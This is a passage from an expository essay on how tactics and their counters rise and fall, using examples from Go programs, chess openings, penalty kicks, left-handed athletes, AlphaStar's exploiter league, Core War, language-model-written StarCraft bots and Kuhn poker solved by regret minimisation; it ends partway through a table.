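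There are reasons to expect some change, but no basis for estimating how much. An October 2025 release of KataGo added an experimental feature, off by default, for people who analyse games. If the user steps forward through a line and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, it is more likely to find that move when the user steps back. KataGo's May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training transformers, and a transformer network has since come out. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, praises the new network in *Transformers are here* for "fewer misreads in complicated fights". The network may misread ordinary fights less often, but the earlier transformer was also a strong player and still lost to loops.

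Shin Jin-seo won his July 2026 match without exploiting a blind spot, so it doesn't help assess the robustness of Go programs either. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the match was meant to show that people can improve their play by learning from AI.

*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an August 2026 livestream by Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles. Ke said that the best programs now have a known weakness and that the way to beat them is to play like an idiot. The player makes messy moves, and the program follows along and is slowly worn down, even with a nine-stone head start. Ke also said he could have beaten AlphaGo this way if he had known about it when they played. The post includes no program versions, search settings or game records, so it is only an anecdote. Ke may have been describing the published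 attack. He mentioned that people had first used a weak program to beat strong ones and then found they could do it themselves, and Pelrine had already beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

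## Openings, penalty kicks and how tactics change in frequency

KataGo's developers could answer an attack by training one network on it, but people who lose to a new trick can't all be retrained at once. Some players copy the trick and others learn to counter it, so its success depends on how many have done each. Evolutionary biology has an equation for this, and researchers can test it on people using records of chess openings, penalty kicks and left-handed athletes.

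A tactic has a *frequency-dependent payoff* if its payoff depends on how common it and its counters are among opponents. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) explain in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* that some opening moves are weak only if the opponent finds the single good reply. While such a move is rare, few opponents have prepared for it, and it wins games. More players then copy it, which gives everyone else a reason to learn the reply. The move starts losing, and players drop it.

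### The replicator equation

Let xᵢ be the share of players using tactic i, and fᵢ its average payoff against an opponent picked at random from the population. Let f̄ be the average payoff across all players. The *replicator equation* is

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄).

A tactic spreads if it does better than average, and it spreads faster when more people already use it, because there are more users to copy.

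In an example population playing rock-paper-scissors, 50% play rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. These percentages match the odds of the earlier rock-heavy player, whose exploitability was 0.25, but here they are shares of a population. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the average payoff is 0 because the game is zero-sum.

| Tactic | Share | Payoff | Rate of change | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
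| Rock | 50% | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 50% |
| Paper | 25% | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 31.25% |
| Scissors | 25% | 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.25 × −0.25 = −0.0625 | 18.75% |

Rock holds steady at first because its losses to paper and its wins over scissors cancel out. At the new shares, its payoff is 0.1875 − 0.3125 = −0.125, so it begins to decline. As paper becomes more common, scissors will recover.

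In the equation, a tactic with a share of zero stays at zero, so somebody has to invent it before it can spread. The equation also assumes that players copy whatever works, but they may instead be copying their friends or the world champion.

### When tactics cycle and when they settle

In rock-paper-scissors, the product of the three shares stays constant as the shares change. Its proportional growth rate is the sum of the shares' proportional growth rates, which here are just the payoffs, and those add up to zero. The population above starts with a product of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.03125. Because this product can't change, the shares go round the same loop forever, never becoming equal, which would make the product about 0.037, and never losing a tactic, which would make it zero.

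If a win adds more to a tactic's score than a loss subtracts, the shares instead spiral in towards a third each. If it adds less, they spiral outwards, and each tactic in turn comes close to taking over.

Delay also widens the swings in the shares, because players who react to old results overshoot. The step in the table kept the growth rates fixed for a whole unit of time, as if everybody spent a season acting on last season's results. The product of the shares fell from 0.03125 to about 0.0293, and every further such step lowers it again. Programs that learn by playing each other can cycle like this, and spam techniques also come and go as filters learn to recognise them.

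Other tactics settle at a stable share. Suppose a surprise tactic scores 0.1 − 0.5x more than the usual one when a share x of players use it. It gains users until it reaches 20%, where the advantage is zero, and loses them above that. If players see results after a delay, they keep adopting the tactic after it passes 20%, because the results they see still favor it. Without a delay, a small gap between the tactic's share and 20% would close at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 per unit of time. With a delay, the share can swing around 20%, but the swings die out as long as this rate times the delay is less than π/2, which here means a delay of less than about 20 units.

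Once the frequency of each tactic has stabilized, both have the same payoff. A tactic's payoff can therefore depend on its frequency even if its win rate is no better than its rivals' today, because the tactic may already have become common enough to lose its advantage.

### Chess openings

Lappo and colleagues studied 3.45 million games played between 1971 and 2019 by players rated about 2000 or higher, which is roughly master level. They took a position, counted how often players chose each move every year, and modelled how one year's counts lead to the next:

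expected share of move i next year = wᵢxᵢ / (the sum of wⱼxⱼ over all moves j).

If every weight w is the same, players are copying last year's moves at random and only chance changes the shares. A move with an above-average weight spreads. The model is the replicator equation in yearly steps, except that w measures how readily players adopt a move, which may have little to do with how well it scores. The weight can depend on the move's share last year, its average result, its average result among the 50 highest-rated players, and how often those 50 played it. The researchers fitted the model to three positions, using data from 1980 onward.

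The largest set contained over a million games in which White opened by moving the queen's pawn two squares. Black's main replies are to copy the move (d5) or bring out a knight (Nf6). On average, d5 became more common until about 2005 and then less common, while Nf6 did the reverse. Players chose each reply more often than expected from random copying when it was rare, and less often when it was common. For d5, the difference reached 1.9 percentage points in a year. Win rates and the habits of the top 50 players seemed to have no effect on how often either reply was chosen.

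This fits the idea that players avoid whatever their opponents have prepared for, but it is not strong evidence that counters caused the change. The model shows that choices depended on frequency, but not that payoffs did. If d5 had declined because opponents had learned to beat it, its results should have helped to predict the decline. The two replies also account for nearly all the games, so one rises when the other falls, and the evidence is a single slow rise and fall over 40 years. Any share that rose and then fell might look similar, whatever the cause. Lappo and colleagues mention drift and changes in general playing style as other possible causes.

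In the Caro-Kann Defence, results did affect which move players chose. On the third move, White can exchange pawns (exd5) or push past (e5), and exchanging became less and less popular. In the model, this decline is associated with White's poor results after the exchange, along with some dependence on frequency. This is the closest of the three to a tactic being countered, since Black can equalise after the exchange. But engines also rate the push as better, and players may have learned that from a computer instead of from their losses.

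The third position comes from the Najdorf Sicilian, a sharp opening in which White's small pawn move h3 suddenly became fashionable. However common h3 already was, players chose it more often than random copying predicts, so its spread shows no sign of a counter. How well the top 50 players had done with the move predicted its use. Lappo and colleagues call this prestige bias, meaning that players imitate the elite. But strong engines rate quiet pawn moves at the side of the board highly, and elite players often have teams who study engine suggestions for them. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a master who copies a grandmaster's successful h3 from one who sees the game, checks the move with an engine and agrees with it.

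Engines may also have reduced how long a new trick keeps working. They became widely available to elite players from the late 1990s, and they can find the right answer to a new move in seconds, when a person might have needed days. A player can no longer catch many opponents with the same surprise. Lappo and colleagues suggest this as one reason why chess differs from Go, where Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014) found players *following* the crowd on one of the opening moves in about 31,000 games. Go had no engines of human strength until the past decade or so, so studying one position in depth was less useful. This is a reasonable guess, but the two studies also used different methods.

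### Penalty kicks

Penalty kicks are much simpler than chess openings. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so a goalkeeper who waits to see its direction will be too late, and both players have to commit at the same moment. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) covers 1,417 penalties taken between 1995 and 2000, mostly in the Spanish, Italian and English leagues.

Every kicker has a natural side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. Palacios-Huerta counted shots down the middle as natural too, because professionals told him they found these as easy as shots to their natural side. The table shows how often kickers scored.

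| | Goalkeeper goes to the weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to the natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to the weaker side | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| Kicker shoots to the natural side | 92.91% | 69.92% |

At equilibrium, each player mixes the two sides so that the other gains nothing by preferring one. Let g be how often the goalkeeper goes to the weaker side. The kicker does equally well on both sides when

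58.30g + 94.97(1 − g) = 92.91g + 69.92(1 − g),

which gives g = 25.05 / 59.66, or 41.99%. Let k be how often the kicker shoots to the weaker side. The goalkeeper does equally well on both sides when

58.30k + 92.91(1 − k) = 94.97k + 69.92(1 − k),

which gives k = 22.99 / 59.66, or 38.54%. Kickers would then score 79.6% of the time.

The 42 players with at least 30 penalties each came close to the equilibrium frequencies. The kickers among them shot to the weaker side 39.98% of the time, and the goalkeepers went there 42.31% of the time. Going by the table, a goalkeeper who exploited the kickers' slight excess by always going to the weaker side would stop about one more penalty in 200. If kickers always shot to their natural side, goalkeepers could always go there too and cut the scoring rate to 69.9%.

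Palacios-Huerta also tested the 42 players individually. Three had success rates that differed significantly between the two sides, when about two would be expected to by chance. The players' sequences of choices also looked random, which is unusual because people trying to be random normally switch too often. Walker and Wooders (2001) found that professional tennis players switched too often when serving, even though they won equally often on both sides. Palacios-Huerta later found similar success rates on both sides and random-looking choices in Diego Maradona's career penalties, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021).

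The individual tests are weak, however. One kicker scored with 74% of his shots to one side and 90% to the other, but 39 penalties were too few to show that the difference was real. The combined tests are stronger. The one on kickers' results would have had a 70% chance of detecting goalkeepers who picked sides at random with equal odds. Players who take penalties less often may also fit the theory less closely. A rough calculation from Palacios-Huerta's breakdown of all 1,417 penalties gives a scoring rate of about 82% on the natural side and 77% on the weaker one, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

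Counter-tactics are a good explanation for these figures. Television showed virtually every penalty, and players kept written records of their opponents' habits, so a kicker who favoured one side too much could expect goalkeepers to find out quickly. Fashion would not make kicks to the two sides equally successful. But the figures cover only play that had already reached equilibrium. They don't include a period when kickers were predictable and goalkeepers caught up, so they can't show that the equilibrium came about this way.

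### Left-handers

About one person in ten is left-handed, so right-handed athletes train mostly against other right-handers. *The Southpaw Advantage?* (Baker and Schorer, 2013) describes the theory that this gives left-handers an edge in fast sports, where athletes anticipate an opponent's movements using rules of thumb learned mainly from right-handers. These rules would be learned shortcuts, and facing a left-hander would be a distribution shift. If the theory is right, the advantage should shrink as left-handers become more common and opponents get used to them.

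A competing theory is that left-handers are better at some sports regardless of how common they are, though both theories could be true. This advantage might exist because the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand, also does much of the judging of space and timing.

*Prevalence of left-handers and their role in antagonistic sports* (Simon, Loffing and Frasnelli, 2025) determined the playing hand of about 15,000 athletes who had reached a world top 300 between 2004 and 2023 (from 2009 in badminton).

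| Sport | Left-handed women | Left-handed men |
|---|---|---|
| Foil fencing | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Table tennis | 15.6% | 23.7% |
| Épée fencing | 16.5% | 21.0% |
| Sabre fencing | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| Tennis | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| Badminton | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| General population | 9.5% | 11.6% |

Left-handers are clearly over-represented in foil, épée and table tennis, where athletes have very little time to react and a wrong guess should do the most harm. Earlier research found no such excess in javelin, darts or bowling, where there is no opponent to confuse. Both findings support the rarity theory.

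Simon and colleagues also found evidence that seems to count against the idea that familiarity removes left-handers' advantage. In women's fencing and table tennis, and in men's épée, the share of left-handers was higher near the top of the rankings, so top athletes must meet left-handers more often than lower-ranked athletes do. They also prepare for them. Ten of the 12 teams that won medals in foil and épée at the 2024 Olympics had at least one left-hander to practise with. If familiarity removes the advantage, it should be smallest at the top.

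But left-handers' share can grow toward the top even if their advantage is the same at every level. Suppose skill follows a bell curve, a tenth of the population is left-handed, and left-handers are better by 0.3 standard deviations on average. They would make up about 19% of the people above a standard that one right-hander in 100 reaches, and about 23% above a standard that one in 1,000 reaches. A small shift in the average changes the groups' shares most at the extremes. A constant advantage of either kind would therefore produce the pattern in the rankings, so the pattern doesn't help much in choosing between the theories.

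Fight records allow a more direct test. Richardson and Gilman (2019), in *Left-handedness is associated with greater fighting success in humans*, compared left- and right-handers among 11,759 boxers, classed by stance, and 2,100 mixed martial artists. Left-handers were over-represented and slightly more successful. A randomly chosen left-hander had a better record than a randomly chosen right-hander 52% to 55% of the time, depending on the group and the measure. An effect this small is easy to miss, and Baker and Schorer had found no significant difference in a smaller set of mixed martial arts records.

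Richardson and Gilman then checked whether the advantage depended on rarity. If it did, left-handed women should have had the bigger advantage, because left-handers made up 12.5% of the female boxers and 17% of the male ones. Their advantage was bigger, but by so little that chance could easily account for it. With only 164 left-handed women and two groups to compare, the test could hardly have settled the question. Richardson and Gilman say that nobody has yet convincingly shown that the advantage depends on frequency, and they suggest comparing leagues with different shares of left-handers.

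Evidence from changes over time is mixed. In men's tennis, left-handers were more common near the top of the rankings in the early 1970s but not in later years, as one would expect if opponents had adapted. Simon and colleagues point out that changes in the sport, training or recruitment could also affect such figures. In boxing, by contrast, Loffing and Hagemann (2015) found in *Pushing through evolution?* that the share of boxers with a left-handed stance rose in the annual ratings from 1924 to 2012, peaking at 30%. These boxers were over-represented in at most seven of the 89 years, though they had better win-loss ratios than right-handers.

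The replicator equation would explain the rise in the share of left-handed boxers as the spread of a stance that wins more than average. Boxers can choose their stance, unlike their dominant hand. Vasyl Lomachenko, for example, fought left-handed although he said he used his right hand for most things. But *A brief history of southpaws* (Armit, 2021) describes how left-handed boxers also faced prejudice and pressure to conform. If trainers used to turn left-handers into right-handed boxers and gradually stopped, the share would have risen even if the stance gave no advantage.

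## StarCraft agents trained in a league of exploiters

When programs train by playing each other, strategies can rise and fall within days. Similar changes in chess openings can take decades because thousands of people have to learn each counter. Programs that learn StarCraft II, a video game with a counter for almost every plan, tend to forget how to beat old tactics. DeepMind tried to prevent this by training extra opponents to look for its main programs' weaknesses.

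StarCraft players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. They act at the same time and see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), each with different units.

### MaNa's win

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), these versions could see everything visible to their units at once, whereas people have to move a camera around the map. On 24 January 2019, MaNa won a live game against a prototype that also had to use a camera.

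AlphaStar was marching a large army towards MaNa's base when he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar marched the whole army home, though The Escapist judged that it could have ignored the units and continued its attack. It responded to further raids in the same way, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger army. The raids may not have decided the game. In a forum thread, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a commenter reported that MaNa said they hadn't won it for him.

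In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considered three explanations for the prototype's loss to MaNa. The prototype may have struggled with the camera, it may have had too little training, or all the versions may have had obvious flaws that MaNa needed a few games to find. Korzekwa favoured the first two. The prototype had trained for only seven days, and agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa. But he couldn't rule out a flaw shared by all the versions, because an agent learns to counter only the tactics its training opponents use.

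The prototype had trained against opponents from an early version of DeepMind's league, so plain self-play can't have caused this loss. Its internal rating was above 7000, almost the same as that of a version without the camera, but this rating was based on games against training partners and didn't predict how it would respond to the raids.

### Why self-play forgets

Suppose StarCraft had only three plans: rush the opponent early with a few units, build up the economy first, or defend. Rushing beats economy in 80% of games, economy beats defence in 80%, and defence beats rushing in 65%. A program that starts with economy and trains only against its latest version learns to rush, then to defend, and then to build up its economy again. While its opponent is defending, the program gets no practice against rushes, and later training can overwrite what it had learned about them.

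*Fictitious self-play* avoids this by training against an equal mix of all earlier versions. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mix converges to a Nash equilibrium. Here the equilibrium is to rush 40% of the time, build up the economy 20% of the time and defend 40% of the time. Against this mix, each plan wins half its games.

When a program trains against an equal mix of opponents in a large game, many of its matches are against opponents it already beats almost every time. A rare but effective counter also has little influence on its training, because even if the program always loses to one opponent in 100, those losses make up only 1% of its matches.

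### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues introduced *policy-space response oracles* in 2017 as a more selective way to build a population of opponents. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, summarise the method, which works as follows:

1. Start with one or more policies.
2. Play every policy against every other and put the average results in a table.
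3. Treat the table as a game in which each player picks a policy, and calculate its Nash equilibrium. This gives the odds of choosing each policy.
4. Train a new policy to score as highly as possible against opponents drawn with those odds.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2. Stop when new policies no longer gain anything.

In the three-plan example, the population might start with economy alone. Training then adds rushing, which beats economy. In a table of those two plans, the equilibrium is to rush every time, so training next adds defence. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is the 40–20–40 mix, and the process stops because nothing beats that mix. Self-play finds the same three plans in the same order but then goes back to economy.

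In a real game, the training in step 4 finds only an approximate best response. If it misses a counter-strategy, the process can stop while the population still has a serious weakness.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's league also trains policies against a growing population, but it picks opponents with a simpler rule. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this rule *prioritised fictitious self-play*. The league contains frozen copies of its agents from different points in training. If an agent wins a share x of its games against a particular copy, the chance of meeting that copy again is

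f(x) / (the sum of f over all the copies it could meet).

The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near the agent's own level. For example, suppose there are four possible opponents and p is 2.

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting it in an equal mix | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
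| Chance when favouring hard opponents | 0% | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| Chance when favouring similar opponents | 0% | 21% | 58% | 21% |

An agent that favours hard opponents stops playing those it always beats. If a new opponent counters its strategy and beats it far more often than the others do, the agent plays that opponent more than it would if it played them all equally often, until it learns to respond.

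The league has three kinds of agent. *Main agents* are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. *Main exploiters* look for weaknesses in the main agents, and *league exploiters* look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Vinyals and colleagues gave each kind different opponents and rules for restarting.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset afterwards |
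|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or when time runs out | Always |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or when time runs out | 25% of the time |

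A reset returns an exploiter to the network that every agent started from, which DeepMind had trained to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games. The exploiter can then look for a different weakness instead of refining the one it found. A newly reset exploiter would lose nearly every game against a current main agent and learn little, so when its win rate is below 20%, it also plays past versions of that agent that are closer to its own level.

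An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general, and most of its strategies can be countered. In this way it resembles the adversaries that beat robots and KataGo. Unlike those adversaries' victims, the main agents keep training and can learn from the exploiter's attacks.

This system needs to start from human games. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units usually does worse when it first tries air units, so trial and error steers it away from them before it learns to use them well. Agents also lost reward for straying far from human play, and main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game. In a smaller experiment, agents with all these aids reached a rating of 1,540, while those without human data reached 149.

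The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips and played 16,000 games at a time. Few others could afford this much computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source project that tried the same approach with a smaller league. It generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and trained on it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed.

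### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league separately in shorter runs, using one map and only Protoss players. They rated the agents against a fixed set of opponents. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Win rate against the hardest past version |
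|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced strong agents, but they forgot how to counter some earlier strategies. On average, at least one past version of an agent beat it more than half the time. Agents that played only past versions could still counter earlier strategies but learned much more slowly. Agents trained on an even mix of the two were about as strong as those trained by self-play alone and forgot no more than those that played only past versions.

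All of those runs used main agents alone. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. To measure how hard each league was to exploit, the researchers also compared whole leagues, letting each pick its best mix of players. That score rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters, and to 62% when league exploiters were added.

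The ratings may have favoured agents trained with exploiters, because the opponents included 20 main agents and 20 league exploiters from early in the full league. They were used to this kind of opponent from training. A fairer check used 17 strategies, such as attacking early with flying units, that the researchers had picked by hand and trained without exploiters. The main agents beat more of these strategies as the full league went on.

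The main exploiters also did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. This is reasonable, but each exploiter trained for only a limited time before its reset, so it could miss a weakness that takes long training to find, like the one behind the circular-group attack in Go.

### How strategies changed during training

In the early league of 2018, agents first favoured risky rushes with cannons or with dark templar, attackers that are hard to see. These tactics disappeared as other agents learned to stop them. Later agents built extra workers to strengthen their economy, or sacrificed two flying units called oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers. DeepMind compares this to how human players have overturned each other's favourite strategies since the game came out. The replicator equation describes the same process, except that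 in the league a formula decides who plays whom.

In the 2019 league, exploiters moved quickly from one combination of units to another, while the main agents changed theirs more gradually.

A changing army could still mean that the league was cycling through the same tactics. To check, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium among all the players that existed at each point in training. If old tactics had become effective again, old players would have returned to the equilibrium. Instead, most of the equilibrium's weight was on recent players. For example, one player joined on day 20 and stayed in the equilibrium for five days, until newer players beat it completely. This is good evidence that the league kept improving against the tactics it contained, but it doesn't rule out a counter that no player in the league had tried.

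### The ladder result

AlphaStar then played people on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. The imitation network, before any league training, had ranked above 84% of players.

AlphaStar played on Battle.net under stricter conditions than in its matches against TLO and MaNa. It had to use a camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions every five seconds. It acted on what it saw after a delay of about 0.11 seconds, and usually waited longer than that between looks at the game. In its earlier fights with MaNa, Korzekwa had found bursts of more than 500 actions a minute, a rate he could not confirm any professional had reached in combat. TLO, who had joined the research team, said AlphaStar's control on Battle.net no longer felt superhuman.

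The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each race, against opponents matched to its rating by the service. It won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. All the opponents had agreed to take part, but none knew which games were against AlphaStar. In an earlier test, AlphaStar was identified after 50 games, so the researchers used several accounts for the final test.

Secrecy made the rating a better measure of ordinary strength, but it also gave people on the ladder little chance to study AlphaStar, so the rating was a poor measure of exploitability. MaNa, by contrast, had already played AlphaStar five times when he beat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

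There were signs that AlphaStar might not be robust. In the summer of 2019, players posted recordings of games against opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. These opponents trapped themselves in their own bases with badly placed buildings, crowded their units into narrow passages, and stuck with failing plans. Korzekwa saw similar flaws in MaNa's game against AlphaStar and thought the agents generally weren't learning to defend against tactics that exploited them. However, DeepMind hadn't confirmed which games were AlphaStar's, and the players may have posted only the strangest ones.

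### Whether loops disappear at high skill

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) separate a game into a *transitive* part, in which better players beat worse ones, and a *cyclic* part, which consists of loops. We can do this for the three-plan example by writing each result as the share of wins minus the share of losses, so that an 80% win rate becomes 0.6. Each plan's rating is its average result against all three plans, counting 0 against itself. Rushing is rated (0.6 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.1, economy 0 and defence −0.1.

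| Match-up | Result | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing against economy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Economy against defence | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Defence against rushing | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The difference in ratings is the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. Here the cyclic part is exactly rock-paper-scissors, with each plan beating the next by 0.5. Self-play works well if the transitive part is large, because beating the latest version then usually means getting better. When the cyclic part dominates, as it does here, a win is only very weak evidence of improvement.

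Czarnecki and colleagues proposed a spinning-top model of games, in which loops are most common among middling players and rare among the strongest. If that is right, a program needs many different opponents to get past the middle level, but can rely more on self-play once it is very strong.

AlphaStar's league gives this picture some support. Among its Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted loops of three in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 200 loops involved only main agents, and about three million involved at least one exploiter. The smaller number of main agents can't explain this gap of 15,000 to one. If they were a quarter of the players, about one group of three in 64 would consist only of main agents. But the main agents in this count were successive versions of one agent that had trained to beat its own past versions, and unrelated players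 of the same strength might form more loops.

KataGo is a harder case for the spinning top theory, because an adversary that loses to amateurs beats it. The theory may survive if it describes only loops among players of similar strength, since this adversary is far weaker than KataGo by any ordinary rating. Even then, a program trained by self-play can be free of loops with every strong player and still lose to a weak specialist. Researchers who count loops among existing players will also miss any specialist that nobody has trained yet.

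### Larger populations in two small games

Nobody has published a test of how much training a new attacker would need to beat AlphaStar. Czempin and Gleave ran such a test on simpler populations in Laser Tag and Simple Push. They trained each victim against a group of opponents that differed only in their random starting points, alternating between training the opponents against a frozen victim and training the victim against all the frozen opponents. They then froze the victim permanently and trained new adversaries against it.

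In Laser Tag, victims trained against groups of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. Adversaries took longer on average to start beating victims trained against larger groups, though the results were noisy. In Simple Push, adversaries did no better against group-trained victims than normal opponents had done in self-play. Training against two opponents was enough to achieve this, and adding more brought no significant improvement.

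The defence took much more computation than the attack. Each opponent trained for 25 million timesteps, as long as the victim did, so a group of 80 brought the total to about two billion. Each adversary trained for at most 50 million. The league gives its agents different goals and resets exploiters so that they look for new weaknesses. Czempin and Gleave's opponents all had the same goal, so some of them may have learned much the same thing. The experiment doesn't test whether a smaller but more varied group would have protected the victims just as well.

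### Programs evolved in Core War

Kumar and colleagues studied the same problem in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more short programs, called warriors, run in the same memory, and each tries to make the others crash. A warrior can scatter faulty instructions for its opponents to execute, copy itself to many places, or search for opponents before attacking.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write warriors and then make changes to them. The search kept the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes, which preserved a variety of approaches. (MADRID used the same idea when it kept one football position for each area of the pitch.)

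In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. As a group, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the human-written ones, but on average a single evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them. Most specialized in beating one opponent, much like adversarial policies.

In another experiment, the researchers evolved warriors over several rounds, with each new warrior competing against earlier winners, and repeated this from 96 different starting warriors. When new warriors faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one, the number of three-way loops among the winners fell by 77%. This agrees with AlphaStar's results on forgetting, although the game was very different and the learning method was also different.

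The warriors also did better against 317 human-written opponents as the rounds went on, even when each had evolved only against the latest winner. Evolving against older winners too was therefore not necessary for general improvement. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-written ones, but those opponents were not designed to beat it. Evolving a new warrior against that one alone would better test how exploitable it is.

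Warriors from separate runs gradually behaved more alike, although their code did not become more similar. This fits the spinning-top picture, in which there are fewer distinct styles at higher skill, but the effect was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

### Language models that write StarCraft bots

Language models now also write programs that play the original StarCraft. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) and its October update give each model one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model can play practice games, read summaries of them and revise its code. The bot doesn't learn during the scored games, so any adaptation has to happen within the hour.

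*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) describes the October test, which covered nine models with five attempts each. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest available bots. The top three models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, began playing these bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing to them. Weaker models rarely or never did.

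This resembles the league's emphasis on hard opponents, but it is only a correlation across nine models. Better models may choose strong opponents more often without gaining much from it. Claude Fable 5.1 practised almost entirely against weaker bots and still scored 37%, about level with Gemini 4 Argon.

The practice opponents were also the same 13 bots that McPheeters used for scoring. A model that practised against the strongest ones could look for counters to those bots specifically, so a higher score needn't mean that its bot would play better against others. Even with this advantage, GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written bots. In the September version, the models' bots had also played each other, which tested them against opponents they couldn't have practised against. McPheeters dropped those games in October to make scores easier to compare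 over time.

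## Poker and the choice between safe and exploitative play

Nobody can calculate how exploitable KataGo and AlphaStar are, so their developers learn of a weakness when somebody finds it. In two-player poker, programs can calculate a policy close enough to a Nash equilibrium that no opponent can beat it by much on average. In small versions of the game, researchers can check exactly how close the policy is. But an equilibrium policy doesn't adapt to win more from bad players, and a program that adapts becomes exploitable itself.

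### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is a tiny game invented for study rather than play, according to *Heads up limit poker is solved* (2017). The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card. The first player bets one more chip or passes. After a bet, the second player either calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot). After a pass, the second player can also pass, or bet and make the first player choose between calling and folding. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

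*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) sets out the game's full family of equilibria. In each equilibrium, the first player bluffs with at most a third of jacks and bets three times as often with the king. The second player calls a bet with a third of queens and every king.

These odds make bluffing and passing equally good with a jack. If the first player bluffs, half the time the second player has the king, calls, and wins two chips. The other half, the second player has the queen, and the bluff loses two chips a third of the time and wins one chip two-thirds of the time, for an average of zero. Across both cases the bluff loses an average of one chip, the same as passing. A second player who called less often with the queen would lose to constant bluffing, and one who called more often would lose too much when the first player bet with a king.

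### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker programs find such odds with *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a method that improves a policy through repeated play against itself. It works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that picks every action with equal odds.
2. At each decision point, calculate what each action would earn against the opponent's current policy, and subtract what the player's current mix of actions earns. The result is the action's *regret*. Weight it by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point.
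3. Add each regret to a running total for that action.
4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative. If none is positive, use equal odds.
5. Repeat many times, and use the average of the policies from all the rounds.

A decision point is defined by the player's own card and the betting so far, which is all the player knows. The weight in step 2 is counterfactual because it leaves out the player's own choices, so the method still learns about situations the player currently avoids.

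The table tracks the first player's opening decision when holding a jack. It omits the weight, which is the same in every round here.

| Round | Chance of betting | Betting earns | Passing earns | Total regret for betting | Total regret for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
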